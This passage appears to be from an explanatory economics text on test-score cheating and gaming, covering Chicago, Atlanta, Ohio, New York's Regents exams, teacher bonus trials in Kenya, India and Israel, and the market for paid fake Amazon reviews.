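The last group makes sense because a school's probation depended on how many pupils passed a *cutoff*, a score at which consequences change abruptly. Raising a pupil's score from just below the national reading norm to just above it helped the school, but adding the same number of marks to a very low or very high score did not.

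The threat of closing and restaffing schools was evidently enough to prompt cheating, even though the district did not do this to any elementary school on probation during the period. The promotion rule did not directly affect teachers' pay.

### Erasures as evidence

Erasing a pencil mark usually leaves a smudge that a scanner can detect. An *erasure analysis* counts the answers on each sheet that somebody has changed from wrong to right. Every class will have some of these changes because pupils correct their own mistakes, but an unusually high number suggests cheating.

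Chicago had used erasures in this way in the 1980s. Jacob and Levitt recounted that a researcher, Carol Perlman, picked out 23 schools that had many erasures, odd patterns of gains or tip-offs against them, or that had ordered more blank answer sheets than they could need. On a supervised retest, these schools did much worse than 17 comparison schools. At Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, the exam's publisher found in 1996 that 89 percent of erasures had changed a wrong answer to a right one. Its erasure rate was up to five times that of other schools in the district, and its scores also fell on a retest.

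Deciding how many erasures are too many requires a little statistics. If pupils across a state average m wrong-to-right changes each, with a standard deviation of s, then a class of n pupils whose average is x lies

z = (x − m) / (s / √n)

standard deviations from the norm. Suppose m and s are both 2 and the class has 25 pupils. An average of 3.2 changes puts the class at z = 3, which should happen by chance about once in 740 classes. In a state with 20,000 classes, some 27 honest ones would pass that mark. An average of 8 changes gives z = 15, and chance is no longer a serious explanation.

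The erasures may still have an innocent explanation. A pupil who skips a question and fills in the next dozen answers one row too high has to erase them all, and a teacher may have told everyone to check their work. Neither is likely to produce six extra corrections per pupil across a whole class. But erasures don't show who made them, so investigators have to find that out by talking to people.

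### Atlanta

Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, set each school yearly targets on Georgia's state exam. Staff at schools that met them received bonuses of $50 to $2,000. Principals who kept missing the targets could expect to lose their jobs. Scores rose for most of the 2000s, and in 2009 an association of school administrators named Hall national superintendent of the year.

*The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, the city's main newspaper, had by then begun to question score gains that looked too large to be real. Georgia's education accountability office ordered an erasure analysis of the 2009 exam, which found an unusually high concentration of classes with suspicious erasures in Atlanta. The governor then appointed three special investigators, Michael Bowers, Robert Wilson and Richard Hyde, who could compel testimony.

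The Atlanta investigators reported in 2011 that they had found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 had confessed. Some teachers had given out answers during the exam. Others changed the answer sheets afterwards, and at one school a group of teachers took the sheets to a colleague's house and corrected them over a weekend. This was much more organized than most of the cheating found in Chicago. Jacob and Levitt thought that administrators had probably run the cheating in at least two Chicago schools, but that most of the cases there looked like the work of individual teachers.

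The investigators thought the bonuses had mattered little. Teachers and principals told them about public humiliation, fear of dismissal, and retaliation against colleagues who reported cheating. At one school, a principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils' scores were low.

The targets also made it hard to stop cheating. Each year's target started from the previous year's results, so a school that had cheated its way to a high score then had to improve on it. Suppose 50 percent of a school's pupils can pass honestly, teachers fake passes for another 10 percent, and the target rises by 3 points a year. The next year's target is 63 percent. Even if better teaching raises the honest pass rate to 52 percent, teachers now have to fake passes for 11 percent. Under an honest successor, the school's performance would appear to collapse.

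A grand jury indicted Hall and 34 others in 2013 under a racketeering law better known from cases against organized crime. Hall denied wrongdoing and died in 2015 without standing trial. Twenty-one of the defendants pleaded guilty. Twelve went to trial, and in April 2015 the jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering and acquitted one. The judge sentenced three senior administrators to seven years in prison, then reduced the sentences to three years about two weeks later, after wide criticism. Appeals lasted years, and two of the 11 did not begin their prison terms until 2018.

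Most of the 178 people named in the investigators' report therefore never faced a criminal charge. The Atlanta total is much higher if it counts everyone named in the report rather than only those convicted.

### What happened to Atlanta's pupils

A false pass mark can harm a child directly, because the school sees no reason to offer extra help. This harm is difficult to measure because teachers had the most reason to cheat for struggling pupils, who might have done badly later anyway.

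Tim Sass, Jarod Apperson and Carycruz Bueno, economists at Georgia State University, followed Atlanta pupils whose 2009 answer sheets had unusually many wrong-to-right erasures. In *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (2015), they estimated that these pupils later did worse in reading and English than they otherwise would have, by a quarter to a half of what a middle-school pupil normally learns in a year. The results for mathematics were mixed, and the researchers found little sign of an effect on attendance or behaviour.

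The loss is real, though smaller than the newspaper coverage might have led people to expect. It is also an average, so a pupil whose score a teacher raised from just below the pass mark may have lost little, while one who could barely read but appeared to be doing fine may have lost much more.

### Ohio's 52 schools

Pupils in Ohio usually take their state tests on computers, so there are no erasure marks to check. In July 2026, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2026) announced an investigation in Columbus, where the school district had itself reported anomalies in the spring results of two high schools and was cancelling all their scores. Interviews in Columbus revealed that people had used mobile phones and other smart devices in the exam rooms, according to The Vindicator's *State investigates 2 Valley schools over testing issues* (2026). The pupils may have cheated without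 any help from staff.

The department then told its testing contractor to search the results of the whole state. On September 4 it said that it had found "significant testing anomalies" at 52 more schools. Signal Cleveland's *Ohio flags testing irregularities at three CMSD and 12 Cleveland charter schools* (2026) described the four things that could count against a test:

- An unusually high rate of answers changed from wrong to right.
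- Answers out of line with the pupil's ability, such as a weak pupil getting many hard questions right.
- A score much higher than the year before.
- An unusually short or long time spent on the test.

The first three closely resemble the evidence from Atlanta and Chicago, and the fourth is possible only because a computer records the time. The state flags only extreme cases, such as a pupil finishing a test faster than 99 percent of others.

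Even so, the search covered a whole state, so 1 percent of the tests was still a lot. According to The Highland County Press' *State orders deeper investigation into test score anomalies*, Cincinnati's school district said that the state was reviewing 38 of the 256 tests taken at one of its schools. If each of the four checks picked out the most extreme 1 percent of tests, and never the same test twice, one would expect about ten at a school of that size, well below 38. But pupils in one school share teachers and habits, and a search of every school in a state is bound to turn up some with unusual clusters.

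India Ford, who runs a Cleveland school on the list, told Signal Cleveland that her school concentrates on struggling pupils, who often improve a great deal in a year, and that an internal review had found no misconduct. Her explanation matches the case of the good teacher in the Chicago simulations, and in September the state could not rule it out because it did not yet have the next year's scores. The Steubenville district has six schools on the list, which might share either a teaching method or a way of cheating. The Intelligencer's *Local schools caught up in state testing review* (2026) reported the district's point that an anomaly "does not, by itself, establish that improper testing practices occurred".

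The state had looked only at test data when it published the list, and had not interviewed staff at the 52 schools. It gave the schools two weeks to answer questions before deciding whether to investigate further. Educators it finds responsible for misconduct could lose their jobs or licences, and some pupils might have to retake exams they need to graduate. By September 10, the state had not accused anyone at the schools of cheating.

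## Whether paying for test scores causes the cheating

In Chicago, weaker classes became about twice as likely to cheat after the district raised the stakes of its tests. The Atlanta investigators thought bonuses had mattered little compared with fear and humiliation. Neither city is ideal for measuring the effect of rewards, because all its schools came under the same scheme at the same time. Economists have measured this better elsewhere by comparing schools that offered bonuses with similar schools that did not. New York's high schools provide a different kind of evidence, because teachers there inflated pupils' scores for years without any obvious benefit to themselves.

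### Paying for one task out of two

The best-known theoretical argument against paying for test scores applies even if all teachers are honest. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. When tasks compete for the worker's time, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. One of their examples was the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

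Suppose a teacher can spend her spare hours either on broad teaching or on drilling pupils with old exam papers. The figures are invented.

| Task | Learning gained per hour | Marks gained per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Broad teaching | 3 | 1 |
| Drill | 1 | 3 |

On a flat salary, the teacher puts in 20 hours a month because she thinks a decent teacher should, all of it on broad teaching. Her pupils gain 60 units of learning and 20 marks. The district then offers her $10 for each extra mark, so an hour of drill earns her $30 and an hour of broad teaching only $10. If she finds them equally tiring and wants to earn as much as she can, she will switch all 20 hours to drill. Her pupils will then gain 60 marks but only 20 units of learning.

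Most teachers care about more than the bonus and would switch only some of their hours to the rewarded task, but their pupils would still learn less unless the teachers also worked longer. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position may do best to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure one of the tasks accurately.

A bonus can still help pupils if it makes teachers work much harder. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, explained why with a similar model. Let f₁ be the learning from an hour of broad teaching and f₂ the learning from an hour of drill. If a teacher spends n hours on broad teaching without the bonus, and N hours on drill with it, her pupils learn more with the bonus when

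f₂N > f₁n, or N / n > f₁ / f₂.

In the example, she would have to work more than three times as long. A teacher who already puts in 20 hours is unlikely to do that, but one who puts in only five might. Researchers who made surprise visits to Indian primary schools had found a quarter of the teachers absent and fewer than half teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also thought that f₁ / f₂ might be close to one in India, where preparing for exams is already a large part of ordinary lessons.

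In the model, cheating is a task that produces many marks but no learning, so f₂ is zero and extra work cannot make up for it. A bonus makes cheating, drill and good teaching all more attractive. The teacher's choice among them depends partly on how easily she could get away with cheating, so the theory alone cannot settle whether bonuses cause it.

### Bonuses in Kenya, India and Israel

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested cash bonuses in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) had earlier studied prizes for teachers in rural western Kenya, and *Performance Pay and Teachers’ Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics* (Lavy, 2009) had studied a competition among high school teachers in Israel.

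| Place and date | Schools | Reward | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–99 | 50 primary schools, drawn at random from 100 | Suits, tableware, tea sets or bed linen, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's pay | A high or much improved school average on the government exam |
| India, 2005–07 | 200 primary schools, drawn at random and compared with 100 others | Cash, averaging about 3 percent of a year's pay | A rise in average scores, for the whole school or for the teacher's own pupils |
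| Israel, 2001 | 48 high schools, not drawn at random | $1,750 to $7,500, where a typical salary was $30,000 a year | Better results than expected in the teacher's own classes |

The Kenyan organizers gave pupils who missed the exam a very low mark, so that schools would not leave out weak pupils. By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the others on the formula that decided the prizes. About two thirds of that lead came from more of the enrolled pupils sitting the exam. The pupils who sat it scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than those in other schools, but they did no better on a separate exam with no prizes attached.

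Teachers in the Kenyan prize schools turned up no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions outside normal lessons. Their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, perhaps because they had learned to always guess. After the prizes ended, the schools' lead on the formula disappeared.

Teachers at one Kenyan prize school colluded with the exam's outside monitors to help pupils cheat, and the organizers disqualified the school for that year. Nobody found cheating in the 50 comparison schools, but a single case is weak evidence that the prizes caused the cheating. Glewwe and colleagues also searched pupils' answers for the kind of suspicious strings that Jacob and Levitt had looked for in Chicago, and found little sign of them.

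The Indian scheme paid 500 rupees for every percentage point that average scores rose, after the first five points in the first year. A teacher whose pupils' average rose by 15 points that year earned a bonus of 5,000 rupees, or a little over half a month's salary. The formula had no pass mark, so teachers had no special reason to concentrate on pupils near a cutoff.

After two years, pupils in the Indian bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which nobody received a bonus. Teachers were absent as often as before, but many more reported giving extra homework, extra classes or practice tests. Thirty percent mentioned practice tests, compared with 14 percent in other schools. The organizers found two cases of cheating in the second year. They refused to pay those bonuses,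 and the researchers left the results out.

In Israel, the education ministry offered bonuses in schools where no more than 45 percent of final-year pupils had earned the certificate needed for university. Some of the ministry's figures were wrong, so it admitted a few schools whose true rate was above the limit. Lavy compared schools in the scheme with schools outside it that had the same true rate. He argued that the errors were as good as random, which makes the comparison close to a randomized experiment.

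The Israeli bonuses raised the pass rate in mathematics by 8.7 percentage points, or 14 percent of the comparison schools' rate. The English pass rate rose by about 5 percent of the comparison schools' rate. Part of the improvement came from getting more pupils to take the exams, as in Kenya, but in mathematics Lavy attributed more than half of it to better results among those who took them. The gains were largest among weaker pupils. Teachers in the scheme were about twice as likely as others to add teaching time in the months before the exam. Lavy pointed out that extra teaching before exams was already common in Israeli schools, so he doubted that the scores reflected new tricks for passing exams. Without a separate exam for comparison, it is hard to know how much more the pupils had learned.

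Lavy also had an unusually direct way to check for cheating. An Israeli pupil's final mark in a subject is normally the average of two exams. Outside examiners grade the national exam without knowing the pupil's name, and the pupil's own teacher grades a similar exam at school. A teacher who wanted a bonus could mark the school exam generously. If many had done so, the gap between the school mark and the national mark would have widened in the bonus schools compared with the others.

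Lavy found no significant widening of the gap and concluded that the bonuses had not led teachers to inflate marks. His largest comparison, which covered all the eligible schools, supports this conclusion, since the relative gap in mathematics was almost exactly the same in both years. In the smaller group used for his main results, the gap went from 0.06 standard deviations below that of the comparison schools to 0.07 above it. That change could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out some inflation. The ministry had threatened to disqualify teachers whose school marks were far out of line, though a class average could be almost 20 points too high before it counted as suspicious.

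These trials differed from Chicago in who handled the exams. In India, teams of outsiders went into each school, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers at a supervised centre at the end of each day. Outside monitors supervised the Kenyan exams, and outside examiners marked Israel's national ones. In Chicago, teachers had the answer sheets and an excuse to erase marks on them. The trials show that bonuses can exist without much cheating when outsiders control the exam, but they are poor evidence about what bonuses do when teachers control it.

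### Measuring score inflation

The usual way to measure score inflation is to give pupils a second test of the same subject with nothing at stake. If G is the gain on the rewarded test and C the gain on the comparison test, both in standard deviations, then

inflation ≈ G − C.

Koretz used this method to study a scheme in Kentucky that rewarded teachers. According to Glewwe and colleagues, he estimated that scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and by much less on the comparison test. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the rewarded test.

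The answer depends heavily on the comparison test. The Kenyan government exam was almost entirely multiple choice, and so was the comparison exam in the first year of the prizes. In the second year, most questions on the comparison exam were fill-in-the-blank.

| Year of the Kenyan trial | Gain on the rewarded exam | Gain on the comparison exam | Main format of the comparison exam |
|---|---|---|---|
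| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | Multiple choice |
| Second | 0.14 | −0.02 | Blanks to fill in |

The subtraction shows no inflation in the first year. But a pupil who has learned to guess instead of leaving a blank will do better on any multiple-choice exam, so a comparison exam in the same format cannot detect that kind of coaching. In the second year, the whole gain looks like inflation. These figures are imprecise, and the second-year difference between the two exams could be due to chance.

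A comparison test can also make inflation look larger than it is. Pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result, which was also a concern with the Chicago retest. The comparison test may cover topics the school was never supposed to teach.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked the rewarded test itself for inflated scores by comparing results on questions from earlier exams, which teachers could have drilled, with results on new ones. By the second year, pupils in bonus schools were ahead by 4.3 percentage points on the old questions and 3.9 on the new ones. They were also ahead on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way.

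Glewwe and colleagues doubted that this proved a broad improvement, because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice and exam technique might have helped. But pupils in the bonus schools gained almost as much on questions that required them to produce their own answer. The science and social studies results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest two-task model, in which effort on rewarded subjects comes at the expense of the others. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that better language skills, which can help a child learn from a science book, accounted for much of the gain in the unrewarded subjects.

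The Indian and Kenyan schemes differed in too many ways to identify one reason for the different results. Rewards for individual teachers may encourage more useful work than rewards for whole schools. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations over two years, and school-wide ones raised them by 0.15. The Kenyan prizes were all school-wide. They were also explicitly temporary, which gave teachers less reason to work on improvements that take time.

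A comparison test cannot distinguish gaming from cheating, because both raise only the rewarded score. It also misses some of the harm gaming does. If every school spends three weeks of lessons on drill, the best schools may still come out on top, and scores will remain a good guide to which pupils know more, but the pupils will have lost those three weeks. An article in Education Next about Holmström's work argued that policymakers should worry more about this lost time than about the correlation between scores and achievement. Campbell's law covers this kind of harm, but Goodhart's sentence does not.

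### Too many pupils with exactly 65

The Regents Examinations are New York State's high school exit exams. In the 2000s, a pupil needed at least 65 out of 100 in five core subjects to earn the standard Regents diploma. A score of 55 was enough for a lower diploma, which the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions that leave room for judgment.

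In 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that far too many pupils were getting exactly the marks they needed. It had obtained the data under the state's freedom of information law and asked a group of economists to analyze them. On the history exam, a score of 65 was 14 times as common as a score of 64 (Andrews, 2016, *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*). Dee, Dobbie and colleagues later studied 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010 (2019, *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*).

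They use the *bunching method*. Without interference, the number of pupils should change smoothly from one score to the next. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the number of pupils at scores nobody had a reason to change, extend it across the cutoff, and compare it with the actual numbers there. In an invented example, the curve predicts 1,000 pupils at every score from 60 to 65.

| Score | Predicted pupils | Actual pupils | Difference |
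|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 64 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 missing |
| 65 | 1,000 | 3,100 | 2,100 extra |

The missing pupils and the extra pupils should be the same people, so each difference is a separate estimate of the number of inflated scores. The average of the two is 2,050, or 41 percent of the 5,000 scores that should have been just below the cutoff. The method does not show which of the 3,100 pupils at 65 earned their score honestly.

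Dee and colleagues had to decide in advance which scores teachers might have changed. In mathematics and science, a teacher could usually add enough marks on open questions to bring a pupil's score to exactly 65. In English, one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a pupil on 63 would go to 67. The researchers therefore treated English and social studies scores of up to about 69 as possibly inflated.

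They estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cutoff. The inflated scores made up about 6 percent of all core exams. No sizeable group of schools appeared to be free of the practice. A pupil with a near miss had about a 24 percent chance of an inflated score in a school near the bottom of the range, and a 56 percent chance in one near the top.

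In mathematics and science, nearly all the extra scores were exactly at the cutoff of 65. The state required schools to mark papers in these subjects a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, and a second marker might honestly find points that the first had missed. But honest corrections would also lower some scores and raise others well past 65. Dee and colleagues remarked that teachers who correct only the errors that hurt a pupil, and stop as soon as the pupil passes, are still manipulating scores.

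The city's exams for younger pupils provide another check. These also had cutoffs with serious consequences, but the state marked them centrally, and the number of pupils changed smoothly from one score to the next.

### Why the teachers did it

If pressure on schools or the prospect of a bonus had caused the inflation, it should have been worse where those incentives were stronger. Dee and colleagues tested this with several comparisons.

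| Exams compared | Share of near misses inflated |
|---|---|
| 2001–02, before federal and city systems for judging schools by their results | 60.0% |
| 2008–10, after both systems had begun | 42.4% |
| Schools that had missed their federal target the year before | 44.1% |
| Schools that had met it | 43.8% |
| Schools to which the city had given a D or an F | 43.4% |
| Schools to which the city had given an A or a B | 42.1% |
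| Schools in a trial of staff bonuses | 41.3% |
| Comparison schools in that trial | 44.2% |

The bonus trial is the most convincing of these comparisons because the organizers assigned schools at random. It offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that depended partly on Regents pass rates, and teachers in those schools inflated slightly fewer scores than teachers in schools without the offer. The remaining comparisons are between schools or years that may have differed in other ways, but they also show no sign that pressure made teachers more likely to inflate scores.

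Dee and colleagues inferred that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Dee called the motive "altruistic", Andrews reported. The evidence is indirect because the researchers largely ruled out other motives, and they admitted that they could not give a definitive answer. They found that, within a school, teachers were less likely to give extra marks to pupils who had misbehaved or often been absent, which suggests that the markers were thinking about individual children and helping them selectively. Among pupils who narrowly failed, Black and Hispanic pupils were less likely than others to get the extra marks.

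Shared habits among colleagues also seem to have mattered. The same teachers probably marked both history exams, and schools' inflation rates on the two had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.3 or less for most other pairs of subjects. Where a subject had entirely new teachers, the old rate of inflation hardly predicted the new one.

The consequences of a score still mattered, even if they did not fall on the teachers. Inflation at 55 declined as the state phased out the lower diploma. Teachers also inflated scores on optional exams, which pupils took for a more advanced diploma, so they were not only trying to get everyone through high school. In the earlier formula for when faking is worthwhile, R is the reward to the person who cheats. In New York, the important part of R seems to have been the value of a passing score to someone other than the teacher, which removing teachers' bonuses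 would not have changed.

Teachers can also corrupt scores when neither they nor their pupils have much to gain. In southern Italy, teachers had to copy pupils' answers onto separate sheets. Joshua Angrist, Erich Battistin and Daniela Vuri found more manipulation in small classes there, which they attributed to teachers saving effort by filling in the sheets carelessly instead of copying each answer. A researcher who looked only at the scores might have concluded that small classes helped pupils learn.

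### Taking the marking away from the school

In May 2011, three months after the newspaper report, New York's education authorities banned schools from re-scoring exams that fell just short of a pass. The city then began sending papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them. About half its high schools took part in June 2012, and all did by June 2013. The figures below are for the cutoff at 65, which by then mattered to nearly all pupils.

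| June exams | Schools that began central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking in the first group | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

Manipulation fell by nearly 80 percent after the ban on re-scoring. Re-scoring had given teachers a list of pupils who had narrowly failed and an official reason to look at their papers again. The newspaper report may also have contributed, since teachers now knew that outsiders could detect the manipulation, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

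The effect of central marking is easier to isolate. In 2012, it almost eliminated manipulation in the first group of schools, while the rate in the others barely changed. The researchers found no sign that the city had picked the first group for its honesty, and those schools had been slightly less honest in 2010. They could not tell whether central marking would have worked as well without the earlier ban. But it does remove the motive they suspected, because a marker has little reason to do a favour for a pupil from another school.

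### Who gained and who lost

The reforms also made it possible to estimate how the false passes had affected pupils. Dee and colleagues compared pupils whose scores were in the range that teachers used to change with pupils whose scores were safely above it, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after 2011. This assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is reasonable because the gap in their graduation rates had been fairly stable from 2004 to 2010.

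After the reforms, pupils in the affected range were about 27 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt, and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. Only those who would have received an inflated score had lost anything. The effect on each of them is therefore larger than the average for the group:

4.6 / 0.27 ≈ 17 percentage points.

An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by an estimated 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking the courses required for the advanced diploma by an estimated 9.8 points. The second estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range of roughly zero to 20 points.

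The two results are easier to understand by following 100 pupils who would have had their scores inflated before the reforms but now failed. On the researchers' estimates:

- About 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma.
- About 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway.
- About 17 never passed and left without a diploma that an inflated score would have allowed them to earn.
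- About 10 retook the exam, passed, and went on to the advanced courses, which they would otherwise have skipped.

The last group probably benefited from having to learn the material properly. Failing pupils who retook the exam often scored well above the pass mark, and those who had failed introductory mathematics seem to account for most of the increase in advanced courses. A teacher marking a paper at 63 could not know which group the pupil belonged to. If she cared only about the pupil's chance of graduating, adding two marks was a reasonable bet.

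Across New York City, the false passes produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year and raised the graduation rate among the pupils studied from 75.6 to 76.6 percent. Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found larger benefits in Sweden, where teachers also graded generously around cutoffs. Swedish pupils with inflated scores stayed in education six months to a year longer, and some later earned more.

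Atlanta's pupils, by contrast, did worse after teachers changed their answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that inflating a Regents score could let a pupil graduate, while a false pass in Atlanta gave the pupil no diploma and could hide a need for extra help.

The New York estimates also leave out the effects on anyone who relied on the scores. An employer who treats a diploma as evidence of ability learns a little less from it if some graduates did not pass the exams. Honest graduates bear part of that loss, just as lemons lower the price of good used cars. Dee and colleagues acknowledged that manipulation might change what a diploma conveys, but their method could not measure that change.

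## What fake reviews do for sellers and to buyers

Unlike New York's teachers, who mostly inflated scores for someone else's benefit, sellers who buy reviews do it to increase their own sales, and they mislead shoppers they don't know. A *fake review* is one whose writer was rewarded for a favourable verdict, has an undisclosed interest in the product, or never used it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, uses a similar definition. According to Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), the agency's definition covers reviews meant to mislead, including any for which payment depends on a positive or negative verdict.

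### Free samples, requests and missing reviews

Sellers can influence their reviews without buying fake ones. A charger company might send free chargers to reviewers who disclose the gift and can write what they like. The gift may make their reviews kinder, but they can try the charger, and readers know to allow for the gift. Amazon has at times permitted these "incentivized" reviews and run its own programmes for them, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio note in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021).

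The company could also ask every customer for an honest review and offer nothing in return. This is harmless and may make the rating more representative. If it asks only customers who have already told it they are happy, it is gaming the rating, even though every review is sincere.

Sellers can raise a product's rating without posting fake reviews by getting bad ones removed. Suppose 60 customers give a product five stars and 20 give it one star, for an average of 4.0. If the seller frightens 10 of the unhappy customers into deleting their reviews, the average of the remaining 70 is 4.4. A 2016 law banned American businesses from using legal threats or contract clauses to silence customers. Reviews then became more negative and more detailed, according to *When Businesses Can’t Silence Reviews, Consumers Tell the Truth, New Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2026), so the earlier ratings had probably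 been too high.

### Five stars for a refund

Sherry He and colleagues studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day between March and October 2020, they counted about 23 groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Some people belonged to several groups, so adding up the members would overstate the size of the market.

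A seller posts a photograph of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" and arranges the rest by private message. Sellers avoid sending a direct link, which might alert Amazon, so the reviewer searches the site for keywords the seller supplies and finds the product by its photograph. The reviewer buys it at the normal price, which gives the review Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. The seller asks the reviewer to wait about ten days and then post a long, detailed five-star review, preferably with pictures. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal.

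Most reviewers are paid only with the free product. About 15 percent of the products also came with cash, averaging $6.24 and never more than $15. Often the reviewer has not used the product or even opened the box.

Research assistants picked posts from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and traced about 1,500 products to their Amazon pages. The products were more ordinary than one might expect.

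| | Products with bought reviews | Other products in the same search results |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median time on Amazon | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

Only 94 of the products had been on Amazon for less than a month when the researchers first saw a request, and about 8 percent had no reviews. The high ratings do not prove the products were good, because some sellers may have bought reviews before the researchers saw their requests.

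The products ranged from humidifiers to teeth whiteners, and the largest category, beauty and personal care, made up only 13 percent. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. For about 70 percent of the products, He and colleagues found American trademark records for the seller, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China.

### What a bought review has to earn

A seller who refunds a reviewer gets most of the money back from Amazon, which treats the purchase as an ordinary sale. The main cost of a fake review is therefore the product itself, plus the fees and tax on the transaction. Let P be the price, M the cost of making the product, c the share of the price that Amazon keeps, and t the combined rate of sales tax and PayPal's fee. If the reviewer gets no extra cash, one fake review costs the seller

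M + P(t + c),

and a sale to a real customer earns

P − M − cP.

Dividing the first by the second gives the number of extra sales that the review has to produce before it pays for itself.

He and colleagues put t at about 9.5 percent and c, Amazon's commission, at 8 percent for some product categories. Suppose a charger sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review then costs the seller about $19.40 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of the review. In categories where Amazon keeps 15 percent, the seller needs 3.4. With the 8 percent commission, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales if the charger costs $20 to make, but only one if it costs about $9.

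So at a given price, the seller of a cheaply made product has more to gain from a fake review. This calculation covers only the immediate costs, not the risk that Amazon bans the seller or that disappointed customers leave bad reviews.

The same arithmetic explains why sellers on Amazon have little reason to buy one-star reviews of a rival's product. They would have to pay the rival's full price and get nothing back from Amazon, and any customers the rival lost might go to somebody else. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, a fake reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that restaurants there became more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they faced more competition.

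### How far five reviews move an average

Suppose a site displays the simple average of all its reviews. If a product has n reviews that average A stars, and the seller adds m five-star reviews, the average rises by

m(5 − A) / (n + m).

The table shows this for three products that each start with an average rating of 4.0. Its costs are based on $19.40 per fake review, the figure for the charger that costs $15 to make.

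| Product | Reviews at the start | Average after five fake reviews | Fake reviews needed to reach 4.5 | Cost of reaching 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | $97 |
| Typical of those in the Facebook groups | 45 | 4.1 | 45 | $873 |
| Long established | 1,000 | 4.0 | 1,000 | $19,400 |

The new product can lose its advantage almost as quickly. One honest one-star review would lower its average from 4.5 to 4.2, while the established product's average would barely change.

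Fake reviews add little to an average rating that is already high. If a product has 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, five fake five-star reviews raise the average by less than 0.07. Many of the sellers in the Facebook groups were in roughly this position, so they probably wanted more than a higher average. A large number of recent reviews is itself attractive to buyers, and both reviews and sales can help a product move up Amazon's search results.

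### Amazon's purge as an experiment

After a seller began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of the product's new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then began to fall after about two weeks. The number of new reviews a week nearly doubled and stayed high for more than a month, partly because real customers were buying the product and reviewing it too. Sherry He and colleagues estimated that weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20.

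Fake reviews might not have caused all of that increase. Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. They also tended to start recruiting after several weeks of falling sales, and sales might have recovered anyway.

Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers happened to begin recruiting reviewers just before or during this purge, so they got little benefit from the reviews they bought. He and colleagues compared 74 of these sellers' products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at different times. All the sellers had chosen to buy reviews, and the two groups used prices, coupons and advertising similarly, so any difference in outcomes should have come from the timing.

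The researchers measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which a lower number means higher sales. A typical product in their sample had a rank of about 26,200. They estimate that its rank would have worsened to about 31,900 if its seller had recruited during the purge, but improved to about 22,000 if the seller had recruited at another time. The second estimate is about 31 percent lower than the first and about 16 percent lower than the original rank, but a 16 percent improvement in rank does not mean that the seller sold 16 percent more units.

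The comparison group had only 74 products, which were older and had more reviews than the others. The researchers used statistical matching to make the groups more alike, but this can adjust only for differences they measured. The purge also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, when people changed what they bought.

A further check makes the pandemic an unlikely explanation. The researchers repeated the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later. Both times, the two groups' sales moved almost identically, even though the later date was also during the pandemic. Amazon had also concentrated its deletions on particular reviewers rather than particular products, which makes it less likely that the products that lost reviews were already doing badly, so the fake reviews probably did raise sales.

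### The argument that fake reviews are harmless

Higher sales from fake reviews would not be a problem if the reviews helped shoppers find good products. Economists have taken this possibility seriously, partly because of what they know about advertising. A good new product may fail because nobody wants to be the first to buy it, which is called the "cold-start" problem. Paying for some early reviews could help the product start selling.

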